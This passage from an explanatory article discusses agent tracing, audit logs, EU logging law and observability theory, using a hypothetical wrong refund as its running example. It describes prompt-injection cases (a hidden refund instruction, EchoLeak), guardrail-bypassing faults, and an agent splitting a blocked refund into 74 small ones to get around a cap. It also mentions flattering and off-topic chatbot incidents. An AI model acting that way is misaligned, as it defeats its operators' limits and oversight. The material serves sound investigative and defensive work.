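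Missing events need a different method, because an event that never reached the log can't have a blank field. Each program can number its events in order, so that a jump from 41 to 44 reveals two missing records. Numbering can't reveal records lost at the end of a run, but each program can also write a final "run ended" record. If that record is absent, the trace is incomplete. The span tree also reveals some missing spans. If a span with children is missing, its children point to a parent that isn't there. A missing span without children, such as the payment request in the refund tree, leaves no such sign. When a system deliberately shortens or removes a value, it should leave a marker with the reason.

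An investigator must also know whether anyone has changed the record since. In an append-only log, programs can add records but can't edit or delete them. CNCF's post recommends such a log for tool calls, approvals and changes to an agent's memory, separate from the traces that engineers use for debugging. Someone with control of the storage may still be able to get around the restriction, so a stronger design links the records mathematically:

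h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short value that is practically impossible to reproduce from different data. Each hash depends on every record before it. If someone changed the refund in record 4 from $7,315 to $40, the stored hash for record 4 would no longer match.

A person who could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate every hash from record 4 onwards. To detect this, the shop could send the latest hash to an outside party every hour. If someone then altered or deleted older records, the chain would no longer match the outside copy. Records written since the last copy would remain vulnerable. The agent shouldn't have permission to write to the log's storage, because an agent that can edit files could damage the evidence by accident or on purpose.

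Hash links protect a record only after a program has written it. If the harness paid $7,315 but recorded $40, the chain would still be valid even though the log was wrong. Detecting the error requires a second record from a separate source, such as the payment service.

### Limits on keeping everything

Keeping every message and result forever would be the simplest way to avoid gaps, but these often contain names, addresses, health details and passwords. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe three ways to learn how people use agents: activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. They note that a company running an agent can in principle see all its inputs but may choose not to store them, to respect users' privacy. A central log can increase the privacy risk because it gathers data from many systems, and people without access to those systems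 may be able to read it.

Teams can reduce the risk by redacting sensitive values, either removing or replacing them. CNCF's post calls for redaction before storage, because investigators will search the log after an incident and could expose any credentials in it. Deleting sensitive values later is less reliable because backups and search indexes may already contain copies. Turning off content recording isn't always enough, because an error message may quote the request that caused it.

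Redaction can also hide the cause of a failure. A rule that hid the last four digits of payment cards might treat 7315 as card digits and delete it from the customer's message, the order record and the refund request. The engineer would then be unable to see that the same number appeared in all three. Replacing a value with the same code wherever it appears hides the value but preserves such matches. The shop could also keep the original content in restricted storage for a short time and the redacted version for longer.

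Removing a record from a hash-linked log breaks the chain. The usual solution is to put only a hash of the sensitive content in the chain and store the content elsewhere, so the shop can delete it without affecting the chain. The shop should also mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the content. Otherwise, someone could guess a short item such as a refund amount by hashing likely numbers until one matched.

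Cost depends mainly on how a system stores content. Basic spans are cheap for the refund agent. At 10,000 runs a day and seven spans per run, the shop would produce about 2.1 million spans a month. Cloudflare's paid plan includes 20 million events a month, counts each span as one event, and charges $0.60 for each additional million.

Logging the full context of every model call takes up a lot of space in long runs, because each call receives most of the earlier conversation again. For example, if a coding agent's first context is 5,000 tokens and each later context is 1,000 tokens longer, the 50th context is 54,000 tokens, but a log with full copies of all 50 contains 1,475,000, about 27 times as much. A smaller log stores each message once and, for each call, lists the messages in the context and their order. Every context can still be reconstructed exactly, as long as the log also keeps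 any shortened version that the harness substituted for older messages.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would normally count as high-risk, but a shop's refund agent probably would not, even if it made large mistakes.

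Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

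The Act lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify whether a log must contain the model's version, its instructions or the text it received.

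Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers respectively to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. This requirement covers only content that the system recorded. Cloudflare's seven days would fall far short of six months, so a company using its platform for a high-risk system would have to export the traces and store them elsewhere.

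These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

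ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on AI system logging, could settle some of the details. In 2025 it was a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. An ISO standard doesn't create a legal duty by itself. Following one gives a company a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act only if the EU has adopted it as a harmonised standard and published its reference.

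The text of the three articles therefore doesn't guarantee enough information to explain a decision. A log of times, tool names and status codes might show that a credit agent had rejected an unusual number of applicants, but not what the model had read about any of them. Regulators could argue that such a log falls short of Article 12 because it fails to identify risks. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't specify what a deployer must log to provide one.

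## Observability: what the record allows one to infer

If two possible causes of a rejected loan or a $7,315 refund would have produced the same log, even a careful reading of that log can't show which one occurred. Engineers who design controls for cars, aircraft and chemical plants worked on this problem long before language models existed, and the word observability comes from them.

### Kalman's definition

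In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied machines whose operators can measure only some of the relevant quantities. The quantities they can measure, such as the speed shown on a car's speedometer, are the machine's outputs. Its state is the smallest set of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behaviour. Kalman called a machine completely observable if measuring its outputs over a finite period is enough to determine its entire state. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, describes the same property as the requirement that any two different starting states lead to outputs an observer can tell apart.

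Take a car that travels in a straight line at constant speed. Its state consists of its position p and its velocity v. Every second, the position increases by the velocity, and the velocity stays the same:

p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k)

Here k is the time in seconds. Each row of the matrix A contains the coefficients of one of these equations. The row C selects what the sensor measures, with [1 0] for position and [0 1] for velocity. The product CA is the corresponding row for the reading one second later. The observability matrix consists of C and CA, stacked. Its rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that can be produced by scaling and adding the others.

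```
A = | 1  1 |
    | 0  1 |

Sensor      C        CA       Observability matrix    Rank
position    [1 0]    [1 1]    | 1  0 |                2
                              | 1  1 |

velocity    [0 1]    [0 1]    | 0  1 |                1
                              | 0  1 |
```

Each row describes what one reading reveals about the starting state. With a position sensor, the first reading equals p and the second equals p + v. If the readings are 100 and 120 metres, the car started at 100 metres and travels at 20 metres per second. With only a speedometer, both readings equal v. If one car started at 100 metres and another at 500 metres, and both travel at 20 metres per second, every reading from either car would be 20.

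The rank is therefore the number of independent facts the readings give about the state. The car has two unknowns, so finding both requires a rank of 2. Kalman also proved that once a new reading adds nothing to the earlier ones, no later reading will either. A year of speedometer data is no better than one reading for finding out where the car started, but a single measurement of its position would be enough.

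The speedometer does reveal the velocity, so a system can be observable for one purpose and not for another. Control engineers call the narrower property functional observability, meaning that the measurements determine one chosen quantity. This is closer to what an investigator needs, because the shop wants to know why the agent requested $7,315 and doesn't need a complete description of the agent.

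The test also depends on knowing how the system behaves. If the driver had accelerated steadily from 10 to 30 metres per second, the car would also have moved from 100 to 120 metres in one second, and an observer who assumed constant speed would get the starting velocity wrong. The rank also does not measure precision. If each position reading could be off by one metre, the calculated speed could be off by two metres per second, although the rank would still be 2.

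Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, concluded more broadly that experiments from outside can identify only the part of a system that its inputs affect and its outputs reveal. One of his examples is an electrical network containing a coil and a capacitor whose effects on the current cancel out. If the network starts with no stored energy, the current through it always matches that of a plain resistor, so measurements at its terminals would not reveal the coil and capacitor. Kalman pointed out that E. F. Moore had proved a similar theorem about finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of distinct states. Two such machines can differ internally and still respond identically in every experiment.

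### Diagnosability

Software resembles Moore's machines more than a moving car, because it proceeds in separate events. In such systems, engineers often need to know only whether a particular fault has occurred, not the rest of the state. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the theory of diagnosing these faults to work in the early 1990s involving Ford and Johnson Controls, a maker of heating and ventilation systems. Both companies wanted to identify faulty parts from a small number of sensors. Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a formal definition of diagnosability in 1995.

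A fault is diagnosable if an observer can always be certain that it has happened within a fixed number of events after it occurs. More exactly, there must be a number n such that, for every run s that contains the fault f and every continuation t of at least n events,

if P(ω) = P(st), then ω contains f

Here st is the run s followed by t, ω is any run the system could produce, and P removes unobserved events. In other words, every run that fits the observations must contain the fault. A fault is undiagnosable if a faulty run can continue indefinitely while some fault-free run produces the same observable events.

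Suppose a heating system records only the commands to its valve. If the valve sticks shut, the record will read "open, close, open, close", exactly as it would for a working valve, and a longer record won't reveal the fault. A flow sensor would reveal the problem at the next "open" command. But a dead pump also stops the flow, so telling the two faults apart would require a pressure sensor as well. The heating system that Sampath and colleagues analysed had both kinds of sensor.

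Engineers can check diagnosability before a fault occurs if they have a model of every run the system can produce. The method in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) pairs all runs that look the same to an observer. It then searches for a pair in which only one run contains the fault and that run can continue indefinitely. The number of state pairs grows only with the square of the number of states, so a model with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs to check.

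Requiring certainty can be too strict, and Lafortune and colleagues describe later versions of the theory that use probabilities. They also discuss opacity, a stronger form of undiagnosability that serves security and privacy. A system is opaque when an outsider can't infer a secret from its observable events. Redacting a log has the same aim, so it can also hide the cause of a failure from the shop's own engineers.

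Agents can have undiagnosable faults too. When Zhang and colleagues planted faults that bypassed guardrails in agent applications, the traces recorded an approval, as the clean traces did. A better detector could have distinguished them only if some other part of the trace differed. Otherwise, the applications would have had to record more, such as the text the guardrail examined and the rule it applied.

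### Three causes of the refund

The order system's database has the right total for order 7315, which is $40. But the agent may not have received that total in a usable form. Consider three possible causes of the $7,315 refund:

| Cause | Tool result at step 2 | Order details in the context at step 3 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The tool mislabelled the order number | total: 7315; price: 40 | total: 7315; price: 40 | Correct the label in the lookup tool |
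| B. The harness dropped the price when it shortened the context | order: 7315; total: 40 | order: 7315 | Change how the harness shortens contexts |
| C. The model chose the wrong number | order: 7315; total: 40 | order: 7315; total: 40 | Reword the instructions or the refund tool's description, or change the model |

In every case, the agent looked up order 7315, refunded $7,315 and wrote to the customer. Someone who had only this list of actions could not tell which case had occurred.

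Recording the tool results distinguishes the mislabelled order number from the other two causes, because the lookup tool returns "total: 7315" only in that case. The tool returns the right total in both of the others, so its results can't tell them apart. Recording the context at step 3 can, because the price is missing if the harness dropped it and present if the model chose the wrong number.

The context alone would be enough to distinguish these three causes, since it differs in every row. But if the harness had garbled the labels while shortening a correct tool result, the context would look the same as when the lookup tool makes the mistake. An engineer with only the context could see that the model had received a wrong label, but not whether to repair the tool or the harness. Comparing the tool result with the context would show which of them introduced the error.

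A fix for the wrong cause can look sensible and do nothing. If the lookup tool labels the order number as the order total, instructing the model to refund only the order total will not help, because the model is already refunding the amount labelled that way. A harness rule that blocks refunds above the order total would also fail if it read the total from the mislabelled field. If the harness dropped the price, a rule that checked the order database would stop the payment, but the agent would still not have the right amount.

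Records of other runs can narrow down the causes even if they include no content. A tool that mislabelled order numbers would produce many wrong refunds, so a single wrong refund among thousands makes that explanation unlikely, unless the error affects only certain orders. Dropped prices would occur only in runs where the harness had shortened the context. If the harness shortens the context in 2% of runs, and shortening has nothing to do with the errors, the chance that three wrong refunds would all come from those runs is about eight in a million.

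That would still not prove the harness had dropped the price. According to *Observability, Debugging & Robustness*, models use early context less well as a run grows longer, and long runs are also the ones a harness is most likely to shorten. The model might therefore have chosen the wrong number more often in those runs even if the price was still in its context. An engineer would need to see at least one of the contexts to decide between the two explanations.

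The comparison also requires a record of when the harness shortened the context. A yes-or-no field would be enough and would contain no personal data. The token counts that OpenTelemetry recommends recording could sometimes replace it. Contexts normally grow from call to call, so a lower input count at step 3 than at step 1 would strongly suggest that the harness had removed something, though it would not show what was removed.

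### How software engineers took over the word

Programmers were applying the idea of observability to software by the 2000s. In 2006, Bryan Cantrill, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, published an article on how better observability could help diagnose severe performance problems. Cantrill had helped develop DTrace, a tool that adds measurements to a program while it runs. Engineers could use it to investigate a problem they had not anticipated, but only while the problem was still happening. It could not recover data about an earlier event, such as a payment made the week before.

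The word "observability" became more common as companies divided large programs into many small services that communicate over a network. People often describe observability as having three pillars: metrics, logs and traces. Cindy Sridharan's 2018 book on distributed systems used this description as a chapter title. The three pillars are kinds of data, and listing them leaves open what anyone can learn from them.

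*Observability Engineering* (2022), by Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda, defines observability as how well people can understand and explain any state a system gets into, "no matter how novel or bizarre", without releasing new code. The condition about new code matters because new logging records only future events. If the shop had not recorded the context at step 3, adding it to the log today would not explain yesterday's refund.

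Majors and her co-authors replace the three pillars with properties of the data. High cardinality means that a field, such as an order number, can have very many different values. A status field has low cardinality because it may contain only "success" and "error". High dimensionality means that each record has many fields. Engineers must also be able to explore the data by combining fields in ways that nobody planned.

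Suppose the shop suspects that wrong refunds come from one version of the lookup tool working with one particular model. An engineer can't check this with a counter of refunds per hour, because the counter doesn't record the tool version or the model. Keeping a separate counter for every combination of order, tool version and model soon becomes impractical. With 50,000 orders, 20 tool versions and five models, there would be five million possible counters. If each refund has its own record of the order, tool version and model, an engineer can group the records by any of these fields after the failure.

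Like Kalman's, this use of the word concerns what one can infer from the available outputs. But Kalman's test gives a definite answer about a system whose equations are known, while Majors and her co-authors describe a degree of understanding that people reach by exploring the data. Their definition also extends beyond Kalman's fixed set of quantities to questions that nobody has thought of yet, so one cannot check in advance that a record will answer them all.

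### The dispute over what the word covers

Writers disagree about whether observability includes the reasons for an agent's behaviour. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* limits it to what happened at each step, leaving where and why the reasoning went wrong to debugging and the computations inside the model to interpretability. Shah (2026) similarly says in *Causal Agent Replay* that observability tools show what happened but not which step caused the failure.

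For the refund, this usage gives different results depending on what counts as part of an event. If "what happened" means only the actions, a complete account would leave all three causes possible. If it also includes the text that entered and left every program, the account distinguishes between the three causes and gives part of the "why" as well. For example, "the harness removed the price" describes something that happened and may also be the reason for the wrong refund.

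Shah has a good argument for keeping the two apart. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and the agent obeys. The step that calls the refund tool only carries out a decision the model made one step earlier, so the last visible action is the wrong place to look for the cause. Shah argues that finding the cause requires changing a step and checking whether the outcome changes. A trace that shows a wrong label gives the engineer a specific explanation to test and a defect that needs repair in any case, but it does not prove that the model would have paid the right amount with the correct label.

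Other definitions also cover the reasons for a system's state. Majors and her co-authors expect engineers to explain the state as well as describe it. Google Cloud's guidance for software teams goes further and defines observability as tooling that lets teams actively debug their systems. By this standard, a list of the refund agent's actions is inadequate. Tool results and contexts would explain the refund if the tool had mislabelled the order number or the harness had dropped the price. If the model had received the right total and still asked for $7,315, these records would show that the error arose in the model call, but not what caused it. Even a shop that recorded everything its harness handled would not meet a strict reading of "explain any state".

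Some vendors use observability as a newer name for monitoring, which helps distinguish their products from older ones. IBM's definition, for example, refers to tools and practices for collecting and analysing a steady stream of performance data from an application and the hardware and network it runs on. A product that only charts response times, errors and token use could meet this definition. Such charts would not separate the three causes or even show that the refund was wrong. A buyer who wants to explain failures therefore learns little from the term and has to ask which inputs and results the product stores.

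Treating observability as a matter of degree makes the disagreement easier to handle. With only the action list, the shop can't tell the three causes apart. If it also has the tool results, it can distinguish one cause from the other two, and if it has the contexts as well, it can distinguish all three. Someone who prefers to call the last part debugging can still agree about which record supports which conclusion. Reproducing the failure and testing a repair are separate tasks because they require rerunning the agent.

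### Where the analogy with control theory fails

Kalman's test shows whether a system's outputs reveal its unknown state, but engineers must first specify which quantities make up that state and which equations govern them. Language models have no agreed equivalent of either. One candidate for the state is the context. Shah defines the state at each step as everything the agent bases its decision on, namely the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. If the harness sends the whole context with every call, as Codex does, Shah's definition resembles Kalman's in that the earlier steps of a run can influence the model's next reply only through that context.

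A context is only partly like the state of a car, however. A car's position and velocity determine where it will be in the next second, whereas a context, together with the model's version and settings, determines only how likely each possible reply is. What happens after the reply depends on things outside the context, such as the order database. A context also contains more information than is needed to predict behaviour, since many of its words could change without affecting the reply.

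A more serious problem is that a full record of this state may still not explain the behaviour. Position and velocity are enough to explain the motion of Kalman's car. But if the refund agent's context contained the right total and the model still chose the order number, the shop would have Shah's state in full and not know why the model made that choice. Researchers can look for the reason in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, but there is no agreement on which activations would represent a confusion between an order number and an amount. There is also dispute over whether saved state of any kind can reveal an agent's intent.

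The rank test applies to linear systems, in which each new state is a weighted sum of the old state and the inputs. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the corresponding nonlinear problems. Control theorists have since developed tests for many nonlinear systems, but these also require equations for how the state changes and determines the outputs. A language model's computation is nonlinear, and equations for a whole agent would also have to describe its customers, its tools and every web page it might read.

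Diagnosability is easier to apply to agents because it involves only comparing runs and their records, but the formal check requires a model of every possible run. A team might be able to write such a model for the harness, which has a limited set of operations, but not for a language model's replies. The team can therefore compare only the causes it has thought of.

The shop can do this by experiment, using three test copies of its agent. In the first, the lookup tool would mislabel the order number. In the second, the harness would drop the price. In the third, the harness would replace the model's correct refund request with one for $7,315, to imitate a mistake by the model. Engineers who didn't know which copy was which would then try to identify each fault from the normal production record, with nothing in it to reveal that the fault was planted. If they did no better than guessing,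 the record would be missing something, and the differences between the copies would show what to add. If they succeeded, the shop would know only that the record distinguishes these three causes, and a later wrong refund could have a different cause.

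## What a trace must contain beyond the actions taken

Some faults lie in what an agent received, and a list of its actions doesn't reveal them. Sentry's *Debugging our AI search assistant with agent tracing* describes an example. Sentry sells error-tracking software, and its search assistant turns plain-English requests into queries in Sentry's own search language. During testing, the team noticed that searches on custom numerical fields returned nothing. For example, a shop might record how many items each customer bought, but a search for purchases of more than ten items would find none.

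The assistant's actions would have looked normal, because a search that finds no events is an ordinary result. The team found the cause in the recorded system prompt. Sentry's code had fetched the available fields and written them into the prompt by bare name, such as `bug_predictions_count`, but the search language requires a longer form that includes the type, `tags[bug_predictions_count, number]`. The engineers turned the case into a test, corrected the prompt and confirmed from a production trace that the model was receiving the new names.

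Sentry sells the tracing tool its engineers used, so its account is also an advertisement, and the account doesn't compare the tool with other methods. Printing the prompt to a file might have revealed the same fault, though that too would have meant recording the prompt.

### What happens when evidence is missing

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's inputs help an investigator. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step at which each failure became inevitable. A language model with tools for searching the trace found this step in 30% of runs with the full trace, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without either the inputs or the description of the system. Its accuracy in naming the responsible component fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

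The full trace therefore helped a great deal but left most failures unsolved. These figures come from tests in which the model knew the correct answer to the agent's task. Without that answer, which a live service would rarely have, the model found the right step in 26% of runs. Chen and colleagues also reviewed 184 failures in Who&When, an older collection that records only what the agents wrote, and judged that developers couldn't reliably locate the fault in at least 21% of them.

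A second experiment removed one kind of evidence at a time. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulated agents that update a record, such as a customer's order, before a final check that the right record has changed. In each faulty run, one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step uses the reference and successfully updates the wrong record. Five language models had to say whether each run had failed and which step had introduced the wrong reference.

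With the full record, the models identified that step in 34% to 97% of faulty runs. With a record of steps, tool calls and statuses that omitted results and choices, they still detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They did no better with only generic OpenTelemetry fields, although the OpenTelemetry conventions also let developers record content. Detection was easy only because the final check reported a mismatch. The refund run had no such check, so such a record might have revealed neither the failure nor its origin.

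Removing only the references that components had selected reduced the models' accuracy at identifying an error's origin to zero. The faulty runs came in pairs that differed only in where the wrong reference entered, so removing the selections made the two records in each pair identical. No method could then expect to get more than half of the cases right, so the test's design accounts for much of the drop. When Zhu and Pu gave the models indistinguishable pairs, two of the five named a definite origin every time, even when told to check whether the evidence was sufficient. A team that uses such a model to investigate failures may therefore get a confident wrong answer when evidence is missing, rather than learn that the cause is unknown.

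### What the model received

A trace must include the context at every call so that readers can tell what information the model had when it chose each action. The last context alone isn't enough, because the harness may have removed something the model saw earlier or added something after the model had already acted.

The context should include the tool descriptions, which define the agent's options. If the refund agent didn't pass an unusual case to a person, the reason may be that it had no tool for doing so. The trace must also record tool results in full, because a summary such as "order found" would not show which number was labeled "total". If the harness shortens a result before passing it to the model, the trace must include both versions.

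*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes a logging design that covers most of this. The system, TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), lets researchers change one part of an agent's surroundings and measure the effect on its behaviour. Before each model call, TRACE records the complete context the harness assembled. It separately records the request as sent to the provider, so researchers can catch errors in converting the context to that request. It also logs the system prompt, every tool definition and tool call, and any changes to files in the agent's workspace. The agent has no access to the logging code.

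TRACE places special emphasis on memories, the notes about a user that an agent keeps from earlier conversations. It logs when the harness selected a memory, how the harness turned it into text, where that text entered the context, and whether anything later changed the text.

In an experiment with TRACE, a short memory about the user could change which sources a model cited. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, and each question always came with the same ten search results. In most runs, the harness inserted a memory just before the question. Across 3,000 runs, a memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

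Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. This memory raised the share of answers that cited an article with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such articles in 54% of answers with the memory and 24% without it. An investigator who saw only the searches, the pages opened and the final answer could not connect the choice of sources to the memory.

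The text of a memory or retrieved document doesn't show where it came from. Suppose the refund agent's context contained the sentence "Refund the full number shown on the order." The right fix would depend on whether that sentence came from the shop's policy, an earlier conversation or a customer's email. The trace therefore needs to record the source, version and time of each retrieved item, and link each memory to the run that created it.

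Knowing the source also helps separate what influenced an action from what justified it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing evidence through agent runs, warns against treating the two as the same. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. A trace that links the memory to the refund would explain the payment, but it wouldn't show that the payment was right.

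TRACE works only with a harness that the researcher controls, and Hagar doesn't claim that it reproduces any commercial product. TRACE's record would omit any instructions that a provider added later, as OpenAI does with Codex.

### Versions and settings

When failures begin suddenly, a trace can help engineers find out what changed only if it identifies the versions of the model, the instructions and the harness. Like the OpenTelemetry conventions, TRACE has separate entries for the model requested and the model the provider reports. A trace should also record sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary. Otherwise, an engineer can't tell whether a new pattern of errors came from a new model or a changed setting.

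*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example of a faulty change to instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change to the system prompt. If each conversation's record included the prompt version, an engineer could check whether the remarks began with the new version.

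A version number can show that a model changed, but it can't explain the effect of the change. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. No trace of a conversation could have contained that explanation, so investigators would also have needed a log of training changes. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep such a log for every model version.

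### Plans, checks and links between steps

An agent on a long task may abandon its plan and write another. If the trace contains only the final plan, an engineer who notices that the agent skipped a check can't tell whether the agent dropped the check after it learned something or never planned it. The trace therefore needs to keep every plan, each with a version number and a pointer to the step that led the agent to revise it.

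A record that a check approved an action is also not enough, as the bypassed guardrails in Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed. To explain a wrong approval, an engineer needs the data the check examined and the exact version of the rule it applied. If the shop's check compared the refund with a mislabelled total, a trace that included that total would make the approval easy to explain.

A trace must include blocked attempts as well as approved ones. Suppose a $100 cap stopped a refund request for $7,315, and the agent then sent 74 smaller refunds that added up to the same amount. A log of completed actions would show only 74 refunds within the limit. Including the blocked request would make it clear that the agent had got around the cap.

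The trace should also show how information moved between steps, which parent pointers don't. One way to find a value's possible sources is to search earlier steps for it. For the refund, the search would find 7315 in both the customer's message and the order record, but wouldn't show which one the model had used. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues call such connections candidate links, because they show that information could have passed between two points but not that one supports the other.

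Links can be useful even if added after the run. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model turns a failed log into a graph of which steps influenced which. Another model explores the graph and checks its conclusions against the original log. On part of the Who&When collection, this raised the share of correctly identified steps from 46.4% to 55.2% with the same underlying model. The log contained no new information, so the improvement came from organising and reading it differently. But a model can infer a link that never existed, so a trace should distinguish inferred links from those the harness recorded during the run.

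### Authority and the people affected

A successful payment shows that the agent had a working credential, but not that anyone authorised the amount. A shop's credential might permit refunds of any size, while its policy limits them to the order total. If a customer asks for a refund on one $40 order and the agent pays $7,315, a trace that records only the credential will make the payment appear authorised. To show that it wasn't, the trace must also contain the customer's request and the version of the policy in force at the time.

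The trace should also include exactly what a person saw when approving an action. If a manager clicked "approve" under the words "Refund for order 7315" and the trace omits that text, an investigator might assume that the manager had agreed to pay $7,315, even though the screen never mentioned the amount.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that traces designed for debugging often leave out necessary information beyond the actions taken. They point out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, whether the message contained private data or who could retract it. Similarly, a log might record that an agent booked a flight but not whether the traveller saw the final fare first.

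Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, to see which controls they described clearly. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, and 17 clearly described the limits of an agent's authority. Only two clearly described how to undo or repair an action's effects, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action. These counts don't show how common such controls are in practice, because Shi and DiFranzo selected documents with plenty of technical detail, one person did most of the classification, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. Many of the research papers also had no particular reason to discuss how people could challenge an action.

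An agent's actions can affect people other than the one who gave it the task. If an assistant cancels a group trip, the other travellers may have no access to its conversation or trace. They need to know what changed, who is responsible and how to ask for a correction. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different people different views of the same record, linked by a shared action identifier. A traveller could then quote the identifier in a complaint without seeing anyone else's private messages.

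### Changes in the outside world

An agent's own record doesn't always show the result of its action. When an agent issues a refund for a shop and the payment service replies "refund accepted", the money may not yet have left the shop's account, and the refund could still fail. The shop needs a later record from the payment service to know whether the customer received the money.

A trace should also record the state before the action, because that state may change before anyone investigates. If a shop employee corrects a faulty order record the next morning, an engineer who looks it up that afternoon will see nothing wrong. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The agent may never have seen some of this information, so the harness can't always get it from the context. The shop then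 has to get it from the system that the agent changed.

The table below matches questions about a run with the evidence needed to answer them.

| Question | Evidence needed | Example from the refund |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model have to work with? | Complete context at every call | Whether the $40 price was present at step 3 |
| What else could the agent have done? | Descriptions of the available tools | Whether it could pass the case to a person |
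| Did a tool or the harness introduce an error? | Full tool result and the version passed to the model | Where the label on 7315 became wrong |
| Where did an instruction or fact come from? | Source, version and time of retrieved text and memories | Whether a strange refund rule came from the shop or a customer |
| Did something change before the failures began? | Versions of the model, instructions and harness, sampling settings and change logs | Whether wrong refunds started after an update |
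| Why did the agent leave out a step? | Every version of its plan and the reason for each revision | Whether it had planned to confirm the amount |
| Why did a check approve or block an action? | Data examined, rule, rule version and result | Which total the refund check used |
| Which earlier step could have supplied a value? | Links between requests, results and possible sources | Every earlier place where 7315 appeared |
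| Who authorised the action? | Original request, policy, credential and any approval as shown to the approver | Whether anyone had agreed to pay $7,315 |
| What changed, and for whom? | State before and after the action, and an identifier for the person affected | Whether the customer received the money |

### From causes to evidence

Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would test each one. System factors are parts of the agent's design that stay the same between uses, such as its training, system prompt and harness code. Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The term "cognitive errors" describes an agent's behaviour and doesn't assume that the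 agent thinks like a person.

| Kind of cause | Information especially useful for testing it | Possible cause of the refund |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | System prompt, logs from parts of the harness, documentation and change logs | The harness dropped the price |
| Contextual factor | User's messages, outside information, and the tool's version, instructions, errors and state | The lookup tool mislabelled the order number |
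| Cognitive error | Model's reasoning text, replies and actions | The model chose the wrong number |

Reasoning text, replies, actions and timestamps can help test for all three kinds of cause. An incident can also have several causes. If the model misread an ambiguous label, for example, the cognitive error would be partly due to a contextual factor, and clarifying the label might be easier than changing the model.

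EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From the public accounts, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's defences had failed, but not whether it had mistaken the hidden instructions for a trusted request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To investigate further, they would need the email, the prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning text, and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

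Because an agent's activity log may contain private material, Ezell and colleagues propose that companies remove the sensitive parts before including it in an incident report and keep the complete log for investigators who need it. The report would also identify the exact model and system version and describe the agent's tools.

### Beliefs and goals in rule-based agents

Researchers studied how to explain an agent's actions before language models became common. Many earlier agents followed written rules and stored their beliefs and goals as explicit data. For example, an agent might store the belief that a room contained a blue block and the goal of delivering that block. *Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) proposed letting programmers ask such an agent why it had acted. The answer would come from its beliefs and goals and the rules that connected them to the action.

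A trace should include the beliefs and goals behind an agent's intentions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, by Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, draws on the psychologist Malle's account of how people explain what others do. Saying that someone did something because they intended to is useless, but the beliefs and goals behind the intention can explain it. For example, if an agent refunds $7,315, noting that it intended to do so adds nothing to the record of the refund, while noting that it aimed to refund the full order and took 7315 to be the total gives an engineer a goal and a belief to check.

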